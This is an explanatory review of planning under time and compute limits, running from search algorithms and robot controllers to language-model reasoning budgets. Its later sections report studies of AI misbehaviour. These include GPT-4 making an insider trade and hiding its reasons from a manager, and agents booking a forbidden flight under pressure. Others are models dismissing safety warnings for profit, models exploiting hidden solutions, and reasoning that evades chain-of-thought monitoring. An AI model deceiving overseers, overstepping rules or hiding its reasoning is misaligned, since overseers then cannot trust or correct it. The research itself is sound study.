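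In practice, plans often don't improve smoothly with computing time. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) describes programs that plan a robot's movements by finding a path to the goal and then shortening it. If time runs out before they find a path, they have no plan to return. Once they have a path, it can suddenly get much shorter when they find a different way round an obstacle. The researchers therefore used records of earlier runs to learn when further computing was worthwhile.

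More computing can also make the result worse. Dean and Boddy point out that a robot's observations go out of date while it computes, so a carefully calculated answer may fit a situation that no longer exists.

### A stored estimate at the edge of the search

A program that cannot search all the way to its goal can search part of the way and estimate the rest. Korf (1988), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, applied this method to sliding-tile puzzles, in which a player rearranges numbered tiles by sliding them into a single empty space. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and gives each position at the edge of its search a total cost

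f = g + h

where g is the number of moves needed to reach that position and h is an estimate of how many more the puzzle will take. It makes one move toward the position with the lowest total, then searches again. This is the same division of labour as in the theory that people plan a few steps and use cached values for the rest.

| Puzzle | Moves searched ahead | Positions examined per move | Average solution | Average shortest solution |
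|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tiles | 10 | 92 | 42 moves | 21 moves |
| 15 tiles | 22 | 2,622 | 106 moves | 53 moves |
| 24 tiles | 25 | 4,057 | About 400 moves | About 100 moves (estimated) |

Solutions generally got longer when the program searched less far ahead. With less computing time, it still chose a move, but the choice depended more on the estimate.

The estimate in these puzzles came from a simple rule that adds up how far each tile is from its proper place. It did not start as a cached value, because the program had not learned it. Another of Korf's algorithms, LRTA\*, makes the estimates more like cached values by storing a revised estimate for each position it visits. If the original estimates are never too high, repeated attempts eventually make them exact along the best routes.

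Korf also argued that LRTA\* would always reach a goal if one was reachable from every position. *Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Thomas and Ruml, 2026) gives a counterexample. Six positions, a to f, lie in a row, and the program can reach the goal only by leaving through either end. The stored distances to the goal from a to f are 5, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 5.

A program at d that looks two steps ahead compares b, with a total of 2 + 1 = 3, and f, with a total of 2 + 5 = 7. It moves toward b, which takes it to c, and stores 3 as the estimate for d, the same value as before. At c the choice is symmetric, so the program moves back to d and continues going back and forth between the two forever.

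The low estimates at b and e are misleading, but the program never visits either position, so it never corrects them. Thomas and Ruml's remedy is to use the highest total along a path instead of the total at its end. The path from d through c to b then has a value of 4, because the total at c is 1 + 3. The estimate for d rises, and further increases eventually get the program out of its endless loop. Looking only one step ahead would also have prevented the loop, because the program would have corrected its estimates properly as it moved. A longer search therefore does not always protect a program from bad stored estimates.

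### A search that starts from a trained preference

DeepMind's AlphaZero program, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines search with a neural network. For each position, the network estimates how the game will end and gives each move a probability. These probabilities, assigned before any search, are called the *prior policy*. The program then runs simulations, each of which follows a line of play and updates the estimated value of the moves along it.

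*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the rule that decides which action to simulate next. In a slightly simplified form, the program picks the action with the highest score

Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found for action a so far, P(a) is its prior probability, and n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. N is one plus the number of completed simulations. The second part of the score favours rarely tried actions with a high prior.

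In a made-up example, a program must choose between two actions. Its network gives a familiar action a prior of 0.9 and an alternative a prior of 0.1. The familiar action's true value is 0.2 and the alternative's is 0.8, and every simulation of an action returns its true value. Each action's Q is 0 until the search tries that action, which is also the starting value in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026).

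The familiar action wins the first simulation by 0.9 to 0.1. After 17 simulations, all of them of the familiar action, the scores are

familiar: 0.2 + 0.9 × √18 / 18 = 0.412

alternative: 0 + 0.1 × √18 / 1 = 0.424

The 18th simulation therefore tries the alternative and returns a value of 0.8. The alternative then scores higher for well over a hundred simulations. But the familiar action has a lead of 16 visits, and *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that, after its opening moves, AlphaZero plays the action that the search has visited most.

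| Completed simulations | Visits to familiar action | Visits to alternative | Most-visited action | Action with higher Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 | 0 | Familiar | Familiar |
| 18 | 17 | 1 | Familiar | Alternative |
| 30 | 17 | 13 | Familiar | Alternative |
| 34 | 17 | 17 | Tie | Alternative |
| 35 | 17 | 18 | Alternative | Alternative |

If the program has to stop after 10 simulations, it chooses the familiar action because it has not examined the alternative. If it stops after 30, it still chooses the familiar action, even though it has examined the alternative 13 times and found it four times as good. It chooses the alternative only if it can run at least 35 simulations.

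Someone who saw only the choices would see a program that acts sensibly when it has time and reverts to a familiar action when rushed. It reverts because a shorter search has fewer chances to override the program's prior, which is the same whether there is time for 10 simulations or 1,000. The reversion doesn't require stress, and the program's estimate of the familiar action has not risen.

The length of the delay depends on how confident the prior is:

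| Prior for the alternative | First simulation that tries it | Simulation at which it becomes the most-visited action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2nd | 3rd |
| 0.1 | 18th | 35th |
| 0.01 | 582nd | 1,163rd |

The top row assumes that the program tries the familiar action first when scores are tied. Small design choices also affect the results. If untried actions started with a Q of 0.5 instead of 0, a program with the original prior of 0.1 would try the alternative on the 4th simulation and choose it from the 7th onward.

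*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* proposes calculating the final probabilities directly from the Q values and the prior. In the example, this gives the alternative a probability of about 70% immediately after the 18th simulation, when it has received only one visit. The change removes the delay between finding a better action and choosing it, but it cannot use a value that the search has not yet found.

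The researchers tested their version on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, using a scaled-down form of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. With 50 simulations per move, the new version and the original scored about the same. With 5, both did worse, but the new version did much better than the original. Most of that advantage came from changing what the network learned during training, so the result only partly shows how a trained program performs when computing time is short.

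The network learns its prior by imitating the results of earlier searches, so the prior can contain the results of past planning, like the updated values that people may carry into a choice under load. It can also preserve the limits of that planning. If every search in training stopped after 17 simulations, the search in the example would never try the alternative, and the network would learn to give it an even lower prior. AlphaZero makes this less likely by adding random noise to the prior during training.

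### Four fallbacks that can look alike

A prior policy stores action probabilities rather than values, but like a cached value, it comes from training and applies to the program's current situation. Programs that act in a changing world often fall back on something else.

| Fallback | Where it comes from | Does it take account of the current situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value or prior policy | Past outcomes or earlier searches | Yes, to the extent that training covered it |
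| Stale plan | A calculation made moments ago | No, it assumes that events have gone as predicted |
| Default action | The designer | No, it is the same every time |
| No action | Nothing was ready | No |

Suppose a delivery robot is rolling toward a charging station when its planner misses a deadline. If the robot keeps going, it may have a high stored value for charging stations, it may be finishing a plan it made a second ago, or its designer may have programmed it to keep rolling by default. An experimenter could distinguish these by moving the station. A robot using stored values would turn toward the station's new location if it could see the station there. One following the old plan would go to the old location and stop, and one using the default would roll past the old location.

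### Robots between plans

Modern robot controllers often use large neural networks that take longer to compute a movement than the robot takes to make it, so they generate a *chunk* of future actions at a time. *SAVE-WAM* (2026) explains why long chunks are attractive. If a chunk of 24 actions takes 0.8 seconds to compute, each action takes about 0.03 seconds. A chunk of 48 would halve the time per action if it took no longer to compute, but a robot that makes ten movements a second would make the last movements in the chunk using information almost five seconds old.

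The robot also needs something to do while it computes the next chunk. *World Action Models in Real Time* (Motubrain Team, 2026) compared several methods on a two-armed robot that made ten movements a second. Each chunk covered 2.4 seconds, and a new one typically took 0.8 seconds to arrive. In the meantime, the robot could freeze, repeat its last action, or continue with the old chunk until the new one was ready. The scores below are out of 100 and average five attempts.

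| Method | Picking objects off a moving conveyor | Putting a block into a slot | Putting food into a microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the new chunk | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
| Continue the old chunk, then switch abruptly | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Continue the old chunk and blend it into the new one as the model generates it | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Train the model to continue from the old chunk | 96 | 70 | 96 |

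Waiting worked well when only the robot was moving, although the microwave task took 85 seconds, compared with 69 for the specially trained model. Waiting scored badly on the conveyor because the objects kept moving in the meantime. Abrupt switching scored just as badly there because the old and new chunks did not match, so the robot jerked from one to the other. Five attempts are too few to distinguish scores as close as 72.5 and 70, but the difference between 20 and 96 on the conveyor is large.

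The best method makes each new plan agree with the beginning of the old one, so it works only while the old plan is still sensible. The Motubrain Team note that if an obstacle suddenly appears, continuing the old movement does harm. *React When You Need To* (2026) has the robot follow its current chunk of actions while little has changed and start computing a new one sooner when it detects a significant change. *SAVE-WAM* instead corrects outdated actions before the robot carries them out. Both designs need to detect that a plan is out of date faster than they could make a new one.

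Robots that share a processor can also run short of computing time. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) ran ten robot arms from one graphics processor. An arm could follow an old chunk of actions for too long, or it could use up its actions and stop (starvation). Both problems hurt arms that picked bricks off a turntable more than arms that sorted stationary bricks, so the damage from a shortage of computing time can depend on how fast the surroundings change. The team then tested two schedulers with one arm at the turntable and nine sorting stationary bricks. One always served the arms closest to running out of actions. The other predicted when each arm would run out and gave the turntable arm extra weight, which roughly doubled that arm's output and raised total output by about 18% compared with the first scheduler.

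A robot that could injure someone needs a fallback that doesn't depend on its planner. Engineers can add a much simpler controller, such as one that brakes, and verify in advance that it will keep the robot safe under stated conditions. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control to the simpler controller before the robot reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover.

The handover has to happen early enough for the robot to stop safely. A wheeled robot moving at 2 metres per second that can slow by 2 metres per second every second needs 1 metre to stop. If the planner runs for another half-second, the robot will travel a further metre before it starts braking. The monitor can allow this only if the nearest obstacle is at least 2 metres away. Otherwise the robot has to brake immediately.

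Engineers chose this fallback and checked its consequences beforehand. It is not a cached value, because the robot has not learned that braking tends to turn out well. The guarantee covers only the conditions the engineers considered. Stopping is not always safe, since a drone that stops its motors in mid-air will fall.

### Games that do not pause

Most tests of language-model agents wait for the model to finish thinking. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running while the model thinks. In Freeway, a player crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, a growing snake has to avoid collisions and reach food before it disappears. In Overcooked, two cooks, one controlled by a fixed script, prepare soup.

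The games measure time in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model generates. A game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the lowest time pressure to 4,000 at the highest. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the game uses a default action. In Freeway and Snake, the player keeps moving in the same direction, and in Overcooked, the cook stands still.

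Wen and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. A fast agent used DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without long reasoning, and chose a new action at every step. A planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, to plan a series of actions. The third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. Its planning model reasoned without interruption about the game as it stood when the reasoning began. Near the end of every step, its fast model chose an action based on the current state of the game and whatever the planning model had written so far.

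The scores below run from 0 to 1 and average the three games at medium difficulty, with 32 runs of each game per setting.

| Tokens per game step | Fast agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

When time was short, the planning agent did far worse than the fast agent, because the game used default actions while the agent was planning and the plan was out of date by the time it was ready. In one game of Snake, the agent worked out a good route from a position the snake had already left, then followed it into a wall. An agent that could fall back on quick, learned responses would have scored much better.

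AgileThinker still beat both of the other agents in every game at 8,000 tokens per step when its two models had to take turns and share the same supply of tokens, so its advantage did not come only from running them in parallel. With only 500 tokens per step, the fast model could not make good use of the plan, but too large a share left it with less of the planning model's reasoning to read. The best allowance for the fast model was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games.

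The combination does not always help. When the later model DeepSeek-V3.2 played hard games at 4,000 tokens per step, the fast agent alone scored higher than AgileThinker in Freeway (0.47 against 0.45) and Overcooked (0.52 against 0.45), but slightly lower in Snake. When time is short enough, reading an unfinished plan may not help enough to justify the tokens it uses.

In another version, the planning model wrote a short program that chose each action from the current state of the game, so the plan went out of date less easily than a fixed list of actions. At 8,000 tokens per step, the program did better than a fixed list in all three games, including 0.70 against 0.23 in Freeway. At 32,000 tokens, when the model had time to write a good fixed list, the program did much worse in Snake (0.21 against 0.96), because good play there was hard to reduce to a few rules.

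The games were slow compared with robot control. DeepSeek's service at the time took about six minutes to generate 8,000 tokens, and AgileThinker again outperformed the other two designs in a test with a real clock at that pace. Faster models would meet the same deadline more easily, so the comparison between designs is more informative than the scores.

Wen and colleagues also tried to make DeepSeek-R1 react quickly by cutting off its reasoning at a fixed limit, a cruder method than the effort settings many language models now have. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, its average score was 0.01, compared with the fast agent's 0.39. It usually produced a meaningful action only when its reasoning finished in time. With 8,000 tokens, its score in medium-difficulty Overcooked rose from 0 to 0.66. This suggests that a reasoning model is not automatically an anytime algorithm. Its unfinished reasoning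 can contain a useful answer, but something has to turn that answer into an action, as the fast model does in AgileThinker.

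## How do language models behave when their reasoning is cut short?

Many models newer than DeepSeek-R1 let users choose how much the model reasons before answering, including not at all. A language model generates each token with one pass through its network, and writing out its reasoning lets it use the results of earlier passes in later ones. The *reasoning budget* is the amount of text a model may generate before it must answer or act, so a smaller budget leaves less room to work things out step by step. A model's *trained default* is the response it gives with little or no reasoning.

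### Four ways to limit reasoning

| Method | How it works | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | The user picks a level, such as low or high | The level also changes how the model works |
| Disabled thinking | The model goes straight to its answer | The model may have learned to answer differently in this mode |
| Token cap | The system stops the model after a fixed amount of text | There may be no answer yet |
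| Forced early answer | The experimenter ends the reasoning partway through and has the model answer | The reasoning stops in mid-argument |

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that an effort setting works more like a multiplier than a limit. On programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, its average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased.

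Turning reasoning off does not always save computation either, because an agent that can act repeatedly can replace thinking with trial and error. On tasks that the related model GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost about 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

Effort also affects strategy. In one set of programming tasks, the official solution was hidden in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the second-highest setting. Lowering effort can therefore change a model's approach as well as shorten its reasoning, and either could explain a difference in results between the two settings.

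### Is an answer without reasoning a cached response?

An answer given without reasoning resembles a cached response in that it is quick, depends on what training has stored in the network, and can fail when the problem requires a new combination of facts. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested such problems by giving models a list of variables, the results of several trials and a logical rule, and asking which two variables determined the outcome. The number of possible pairs rises from 6 with four variables to 120 with sixteen. Models trained to reason at length stayed almost perfectly accurate as the list grew, while a model that had to give only the answer soon fell to chance or below.

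A language model's default responses are only partly like cached values, which come from past outcomes. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text, which involves no reward. A default could therefore be a link from a kind of prompt to a kind of response, like the practised key presses that people made in a hurry. Later training often uses rewards, but even then the network stores tendencies to produce text and need not store a separate value for each response.

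Disabling thinking may also change more than the amount of computation. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which receive an empty reasoning section when users turn thinking off. In the smallest model tested, activity at this empty section distinguished harmful requests the model would refuse from those it would fulfil, while activity during reasoning with thinking on did not separate the two clearly. Disabling the parts of the network that focused on the empty section weakened signs of refusal more than disabling parts at random.

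The empty section therefore seems to act partly as a cue to refuse. Turning thinking off may change a model's behavior more by putting it in a context where it learned different responses than by shortening its reasoning. An experiment that compares only "on" and "off" cannot separate these effects.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

A cap on text limits a model's reasoning only to the extent that the model needs to write in order to reason, and models need to do so less and less. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, tests new models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they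 expected.

In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve maths problems without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

The trend is likely to continue as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written text if their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. *Looped* models, for example, pass information through the same layers several times before writing each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) increased the number of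 loops from four to eight and found that the amount of written reasoning stayed about the same for most tasks. A token cap would have limited both versions to the same number of tokens, even though the eight-loop version did more computation per token.

The same limit on text can therefore restrict an old model severely and a new one only slightly. Hidden reasoning also makes results harder to interpret. If a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, the reasoning may have left its default answer unchanged, or the model may have done the same calculation both times and written it down only once.

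### A bias that usually shrinks with reasoning

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, looked for a default that conflicts with the facts of a situation. In each of their 285 prompts, the model chooses whether to attend first to a person or animal at little risk or to an object that faces more immediate damage. In one prompt, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in. The model can first lead the dog out or pick up the e-book reader, and whichever it leaves will stay in the water for another minute.

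The researchers do not claim that saving the object first is morally right. Four human raters chose the object every time, partly because the researchers had also considered other people's preferences when selecting the scenes.

Each model answered each prompt four times. The table shows how often the eight models with adjustable reasoning put the person or animal first.

| Model | At the lowest setting | At the highest setting |
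|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.8% | 27.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32.0% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1% | 2.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.9% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.1% | 7.5% |

Seven of the eight models put the person or animal first less often when they reasoned more, but the drop did not grow steadily with the amount of reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 31% with no reasoning to 6% at low effort, and further effort made little difference. MiniMax M3's rate rose slightly at low effort and fell only when the amount of reasoning was left to the model.

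These default answers still depended on the consequences. The researchers also tested scenes where a sturdy object replaced the person or animal, and others where the person or animal was the one in danger. At the lowest settings, every model then chose the side at greater risk at least 85% of the time. A habit would not have changed so readily, so the default seems closer to a strong preference for protecting living things that doesn't apply when there are none to protect.

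A high rate of putting the person or animal first can reflect firm preferences or indecision. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's four answers agreed on 92% of prompts. They would have agreed on about 24% if it had the same 31% chance of putting the person or animal first in every scene. It therefore had a firm preference in most scenes, and in about a third of them it sometimes or always put the person or animal first. MiniMax M3's answers agreed on only 25% of prompts, compared with the 14% expected if its overall rate applied in every scene. MiniMax was often undecided, which differs from having a settled default that reasoning corrects.

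The preference was present before the stage of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour with feedback and rules. Li and colleagues compared two Qwen3.5 models with versions that had only learned to predict text. After the later training, the share of responses that put the person or animal first went from 28% to 32% in the smaller model and from 33% to 37% in the larger one, but neither change was reliable. The explanations did change clearly. Among matched answers that put the person or animal first, the share that relied on a general rule of protection rose from 44% to 83%. This is good evidence that rewards did not create the preference, so it is unlikely to be a cached value learned from rewarded outcomes.

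### When reasoning repeats the default

The same experimenters found that reasoning could strengthen the bias. They picked eight scenes in which models often put the person or animal first, and asked models about the risk to each side before asking them to choose. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B said correctly every time that the object was at greater risk, then chose the person or animal anyway in 58% of conversations. With thinking off, it made that choice in 23% of the conversations in which it had judged the risks correctly.

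Forcing models to answer early gave a similar result. The experimenters took complete reasoning from four models on these scenes, kept only the first 64, 128 or 256 tokens, and had the model answer. The bias fell in ten of twelve comparisons and stayed the same in two, although it should have risen if a short budget exposes the default. For Qwen3.5-27B, it fell from 66% with the complete reasoning to between 28% and 38%. Each of these percentages comes from only 32 answers on specially selected scenes, but all three of this model's drops were statistically reliable.

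The later reasoning often contained a rule such as "living beings come before property". To test whether such rules affected the choice, the experimenters inserted one partway through a model's reasoning and let it continue. Qwen3.5-27B then chose the person or animal 86% of the time, compared with 57% after a neutral sentence and 52% after a factual reminder that the object was at greater risk. When the experimenters replaced rules that the models had written themselves, the rate fell by 10 to 15 points in three Qwen models.

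Longer reasoning therefore gives a model more chances to identify that the dog is safe, but also more chances to retrieve a rule about dogs and property. Across all 285 prompts, greater effort still reduced the bias in Qwen3.5-27B, so the net effect depends on the scene as well as the model.

### A profit goal and ambiguous warnings

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) studied a bias that an instruction creates. Eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each read a document with an ambiguous warning sign. In one example, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but a safety coordinator pointed out that the total was below the threshold for telling the board. Some prompts included a paragraph that said the assistant's main objective was to maximise profitability and warned against both unnecessary alarms and missed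 risks.

The added paragraph raised the share of responses that dismissed the warning by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. All eight models wrote out their reasoning, but this did not prevent the bias. They acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of this reasoning, yet the share in which they used the profit goal to dismiss it rose from 24% to 36%.

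More reasoning may have helped one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, resist the profit goal. In a follow-up with five models, the goal made o4-mini about 20 percentage points more likely to dismiss the warning at low and default reasoning effort, but only 3 points more likely at high effort. Models that had resisted the profit goal in the main experiment continued to resist it at every effort level.

So calls this result preliminary. The follow-up had about 420 trials across five models, three effort levels and two prompts, or about 14 per combination if they were spread evenly. If about half the responses dismiss the warning, the drop from 20 points to 3 has a standard error of about 27 points, so chance could easily produce it. So also gives no figure for Grok 3 Mini, the other model in the follow-up that had been susceptible. The result fits the idea that reasoning overrides a shallow response,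 but is very weak evidence for it.

### Editing code that already works

Reasoning made little difference to another default, changing code in response to a bug report. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but five recent models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

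The researchers varied the effort setting for one model, GPT-5.4 mini. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, and in 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% at the next three settings up. Each rate is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. In the main experiment, the same model scored 60.5% at extra-high effort. That is 5.3 points below the 65.8% measured here, a larger gap than the 4.3-point rise from low to extra-high effort.

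Changing the instructions had a much larger effect:

| Instruction to GPT-5.4 mini | Correctly left the code alone |
|---|---|
| The bug report only | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone if there is nothing to fix | 88.5% |

The model could usually find out that the bug was gone, but it needed to be told that doing nothing counted as success. Some agents edited the code even after finding that the bug was already fixed. The best instruction made GPT-5.4 mini more passive without making it better at telling working code from broken code. When the researchers applied a faulty fix beforehand, so that the code still needed work, the model wrongly left it alone in 94% of cases with that instruction, compared with 77% with only the bug report.

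This experiment is the closest of the group to a devaluation test, because the agent kept editing code after the bug that made editing useful was gone. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to do this from reinforcement learning on tasks that almost always required a change. If they are right, the default comes from past rewards, as a cached value does. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody compared the models before and after that training. Extra reasoning would not help much if the agent used it only to work out how to edit the code, and not to check whether an edit was needed.

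### When the default is the safer response

Some defaults are behaviours developers want, such as refusing to help with a crime. Yan and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models harmful requests, with thinking on and off, and had another model grade the responses. They also tested the models on difficult maths problems.

| Model | Harmful responses, thinking off | Harmful responses, thinking on | Maths accuracy, off | Maths accuracy, on |
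|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 11.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% |

Thinking made all four models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their reasoning often focused on producing what the user had asked for, such as a detailed tutorial, and overlooked the harm. In the last model, harmful responses almost doubled while maths accuracy barely changed, so greater ability alone does not explain the increase.

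Part of the difference could arise because the empty section acts as a cue to refuse. The same researchers also found that the content of the reasoning matters. When they had eight models begin their reasoning with a lazy approach, such as looking for simple confirmation of a first answer, harmful responses rose by about 10 points on average. They also trained the models further on maths solutions of similar length, with or without such shortcuts. Harmful responses rose in all eight models after training on solutions with shortcuts, but fell in five of them after training on solutions without shortcuts.

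These are fairly small models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The result still rules out a general claim that more reasoning makes a model safer, since these four models would have refused more often with a shorter reasoning budget.

### Do models spend a small budget well?

Theories of human arbitration assume that people plan when planning is worth the effort. A language model that accurately estimates when this is the case could use a small reasoning budget on the decisions where its default response is most likely to be wrong.

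Hu and colleagues found some signs of such flexibility. The models mostly checked each possible pair in turn when there were few variables, but as the number grew, they increasingly went through the trials one at a time and ruled out pairs that did not fit. They switched less often, or hardly at all, for logical rules under which a single trial rules out few pairs. None of the models had been rewarded for saving computation, so the researchers conclude that sensible use of resources emerges without such a reward.

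That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment put no limit on how much the reasoning models wrote, and they wrote more as the problems got larger. It is useful evidence that models adapt their method to the problem, but it doesn't show that they use less reasoning when they have to.

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems at once and a single budget for all of them, equal to either 20% or 80% of what each model would normally use. They also ran each model on every problem separately with different budgets, and used those results to calculate the best way for that model to divide the shared budget.

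The best division of the budget beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Without tools, models fell short of it by an average of 1.16 correct answers out of six. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the calculation uses hindsight about which problems each model can solve and how much of the budget each one takes. Giving each problem an equal share relies less on hindsight, and with the 80% budget it would have beaten the model's own division for at least three of six models.

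Much of the waste came from working through the problems in order. The order was random, so there was no reason to favor the first problem, and an equal share would have been 17% of the budget. With the 80% budget, the first problem took between 17% and 24% of the text that the researchers could assign to a problem. Most models divided their text less evenly with the 20% budget, where the first problem took between 21% and 53%. Every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets.

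Models that could use tools and see their remaining budget also often failed to adjust. Four of the six substantially changed strategy in 38% to 63% of their attempts, and the other two never did. Wang and colleagues then required three models to look briefly at every problem before returning to any. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's coding score from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six, but lowered another model's score on abstract puzzles from 1.22 to 0.48.

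When a model has limited room to reason, it therefore does not reliably use that room for the decisions that need it. Whether it falls back on a default may depend on something as arbitrary as whether the decision came first or last. Sun and colleagues likewise found that models could not reliably choose the right effort level from a description of the task. Starting with low effort and increasing it only after a check had failed worked better.

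### When does a short budget expose a default?

A simple model helps to reconcile these results. Let p be the probability that a model gives its default response, and suppose that each step of reasoning changes the log odds by an average of d:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + n × d

Here b measures how strong the default is before any reasoning, and n is the number of steps. Take a default with a probability of 80%, so that b is about 1.39. The values of d are invented:

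| Effect of each step (d) | No reasoning | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 80% | 71% | 35% | 7% |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| +0.2 | 80% | 83% | 90% | 95% |

The default is equally strong in all three rows, but a shorter reasoning budget makes it more common in the top row, has no effect in the middle row, and makes it less common in the bottom row.

Most models in the protection experiment matched the top row across the full set of prompts. The coding agent was close to the middle row, and Qwen3.5-27B resembled the bottom row on the eight selected scenes. On the same scale, adding the rule about protecting living things shifted that model's choices by +1.50, while the factual reminder shifted them by −0.21, about a seventh as much in the opposite direction. The Qwen3 models that received harmful requests refused by default, and reasoning weakened their refusal,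 as in the top row.

A short reasoning budget is therefore most likely to reveal a default when more reasoning would let the model find facts that count against it. The default is likely to remain if the model never questions it while reasoning, or if it uses a general rule that supports the default. None of these experiments tested defaults about the model's own survival, so they give no direct reason to expect such a default to appear when reasoning is cut short.

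To show that a shortage of reasoning was responsible, an experiment would need to keep the model in the same thinking mode and stop its reasoning at several points, as Li and colleagues did. It should also measure what the model can work out without writing anything, because a model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem this way may have worked out the consequences of a simple choice before it writes its first word.

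## Do deadlines and threats in the prompt change what agents do?

Mentioning a deadline in the prompt changes what a language model reads but not how much it can reason. Stopping its reasoning early reduces the computation it can use, whether or not the prompt mentions a deadline. Most studies of agents "under pressure" only describe the pressure in the prompt, so they provide little direct evidence of how a shortage of computation affects agents.

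### Described deadlines and enforced ones

An enforced deadline can remove nearly all the benefit of reasoning without changing how a model reasons. *Late but Valuable* (2026) compared thinking with a fast mode on 600 accept-or-reject decisions about a simulated process. Thinking took about 2.1 seconds and the fast mode 0.9. With a 60-second deadline, decisions made with thinking were worth 0.123 more on the study's scale. With a 2.1-second deadline, the advantage fell to 0.005 because 54.5% of the answers with thinking arrived in time, compared with 98.8% of the fast ones.

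The wording of a deadline in the prompt affects what agents do. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), some negotiating agents saw a countdown in seconds at every turn, while others saw only a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. The agents with the reminder closed more deals, although it did not include the time left.

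The two kinds of pressure can also overlap. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that nearly all the models tested wrote less when a prompt expressed urgency, with almost no loss of accuracy on two easier sets of questions. An experiment that only describes a deadline may therefore also reduce computation, unless the experimenters fix the length of the reasoning.

### When the rules make the task impossible

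In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), the model made an illegal insider trade under pressure from a manager to perform, then hid its reasons from the manager. Strong instructions against this reduced the deception but did not eliminate it. Later studies of more models found that they differ widely in how often they break rules, and that they often do so openly.

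Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, define "agentic pressure" as the tension when an agent cannot complete its task within the rules. They treat it as a feature of the agent's situation, not as an emotion. Their 1,000 tasks covered travel planning, web browsing, software tool use and medical advice. In one task, the agent had to get someone to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying, but the fastest train arrived five hours too late. The agent explained that no permitted route would work when the task had no urgent wording, but booked a flight as an "exception" when urgent wording was added.

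| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals achieved, low pressure | Goals achieved, high pressure | Rationalisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
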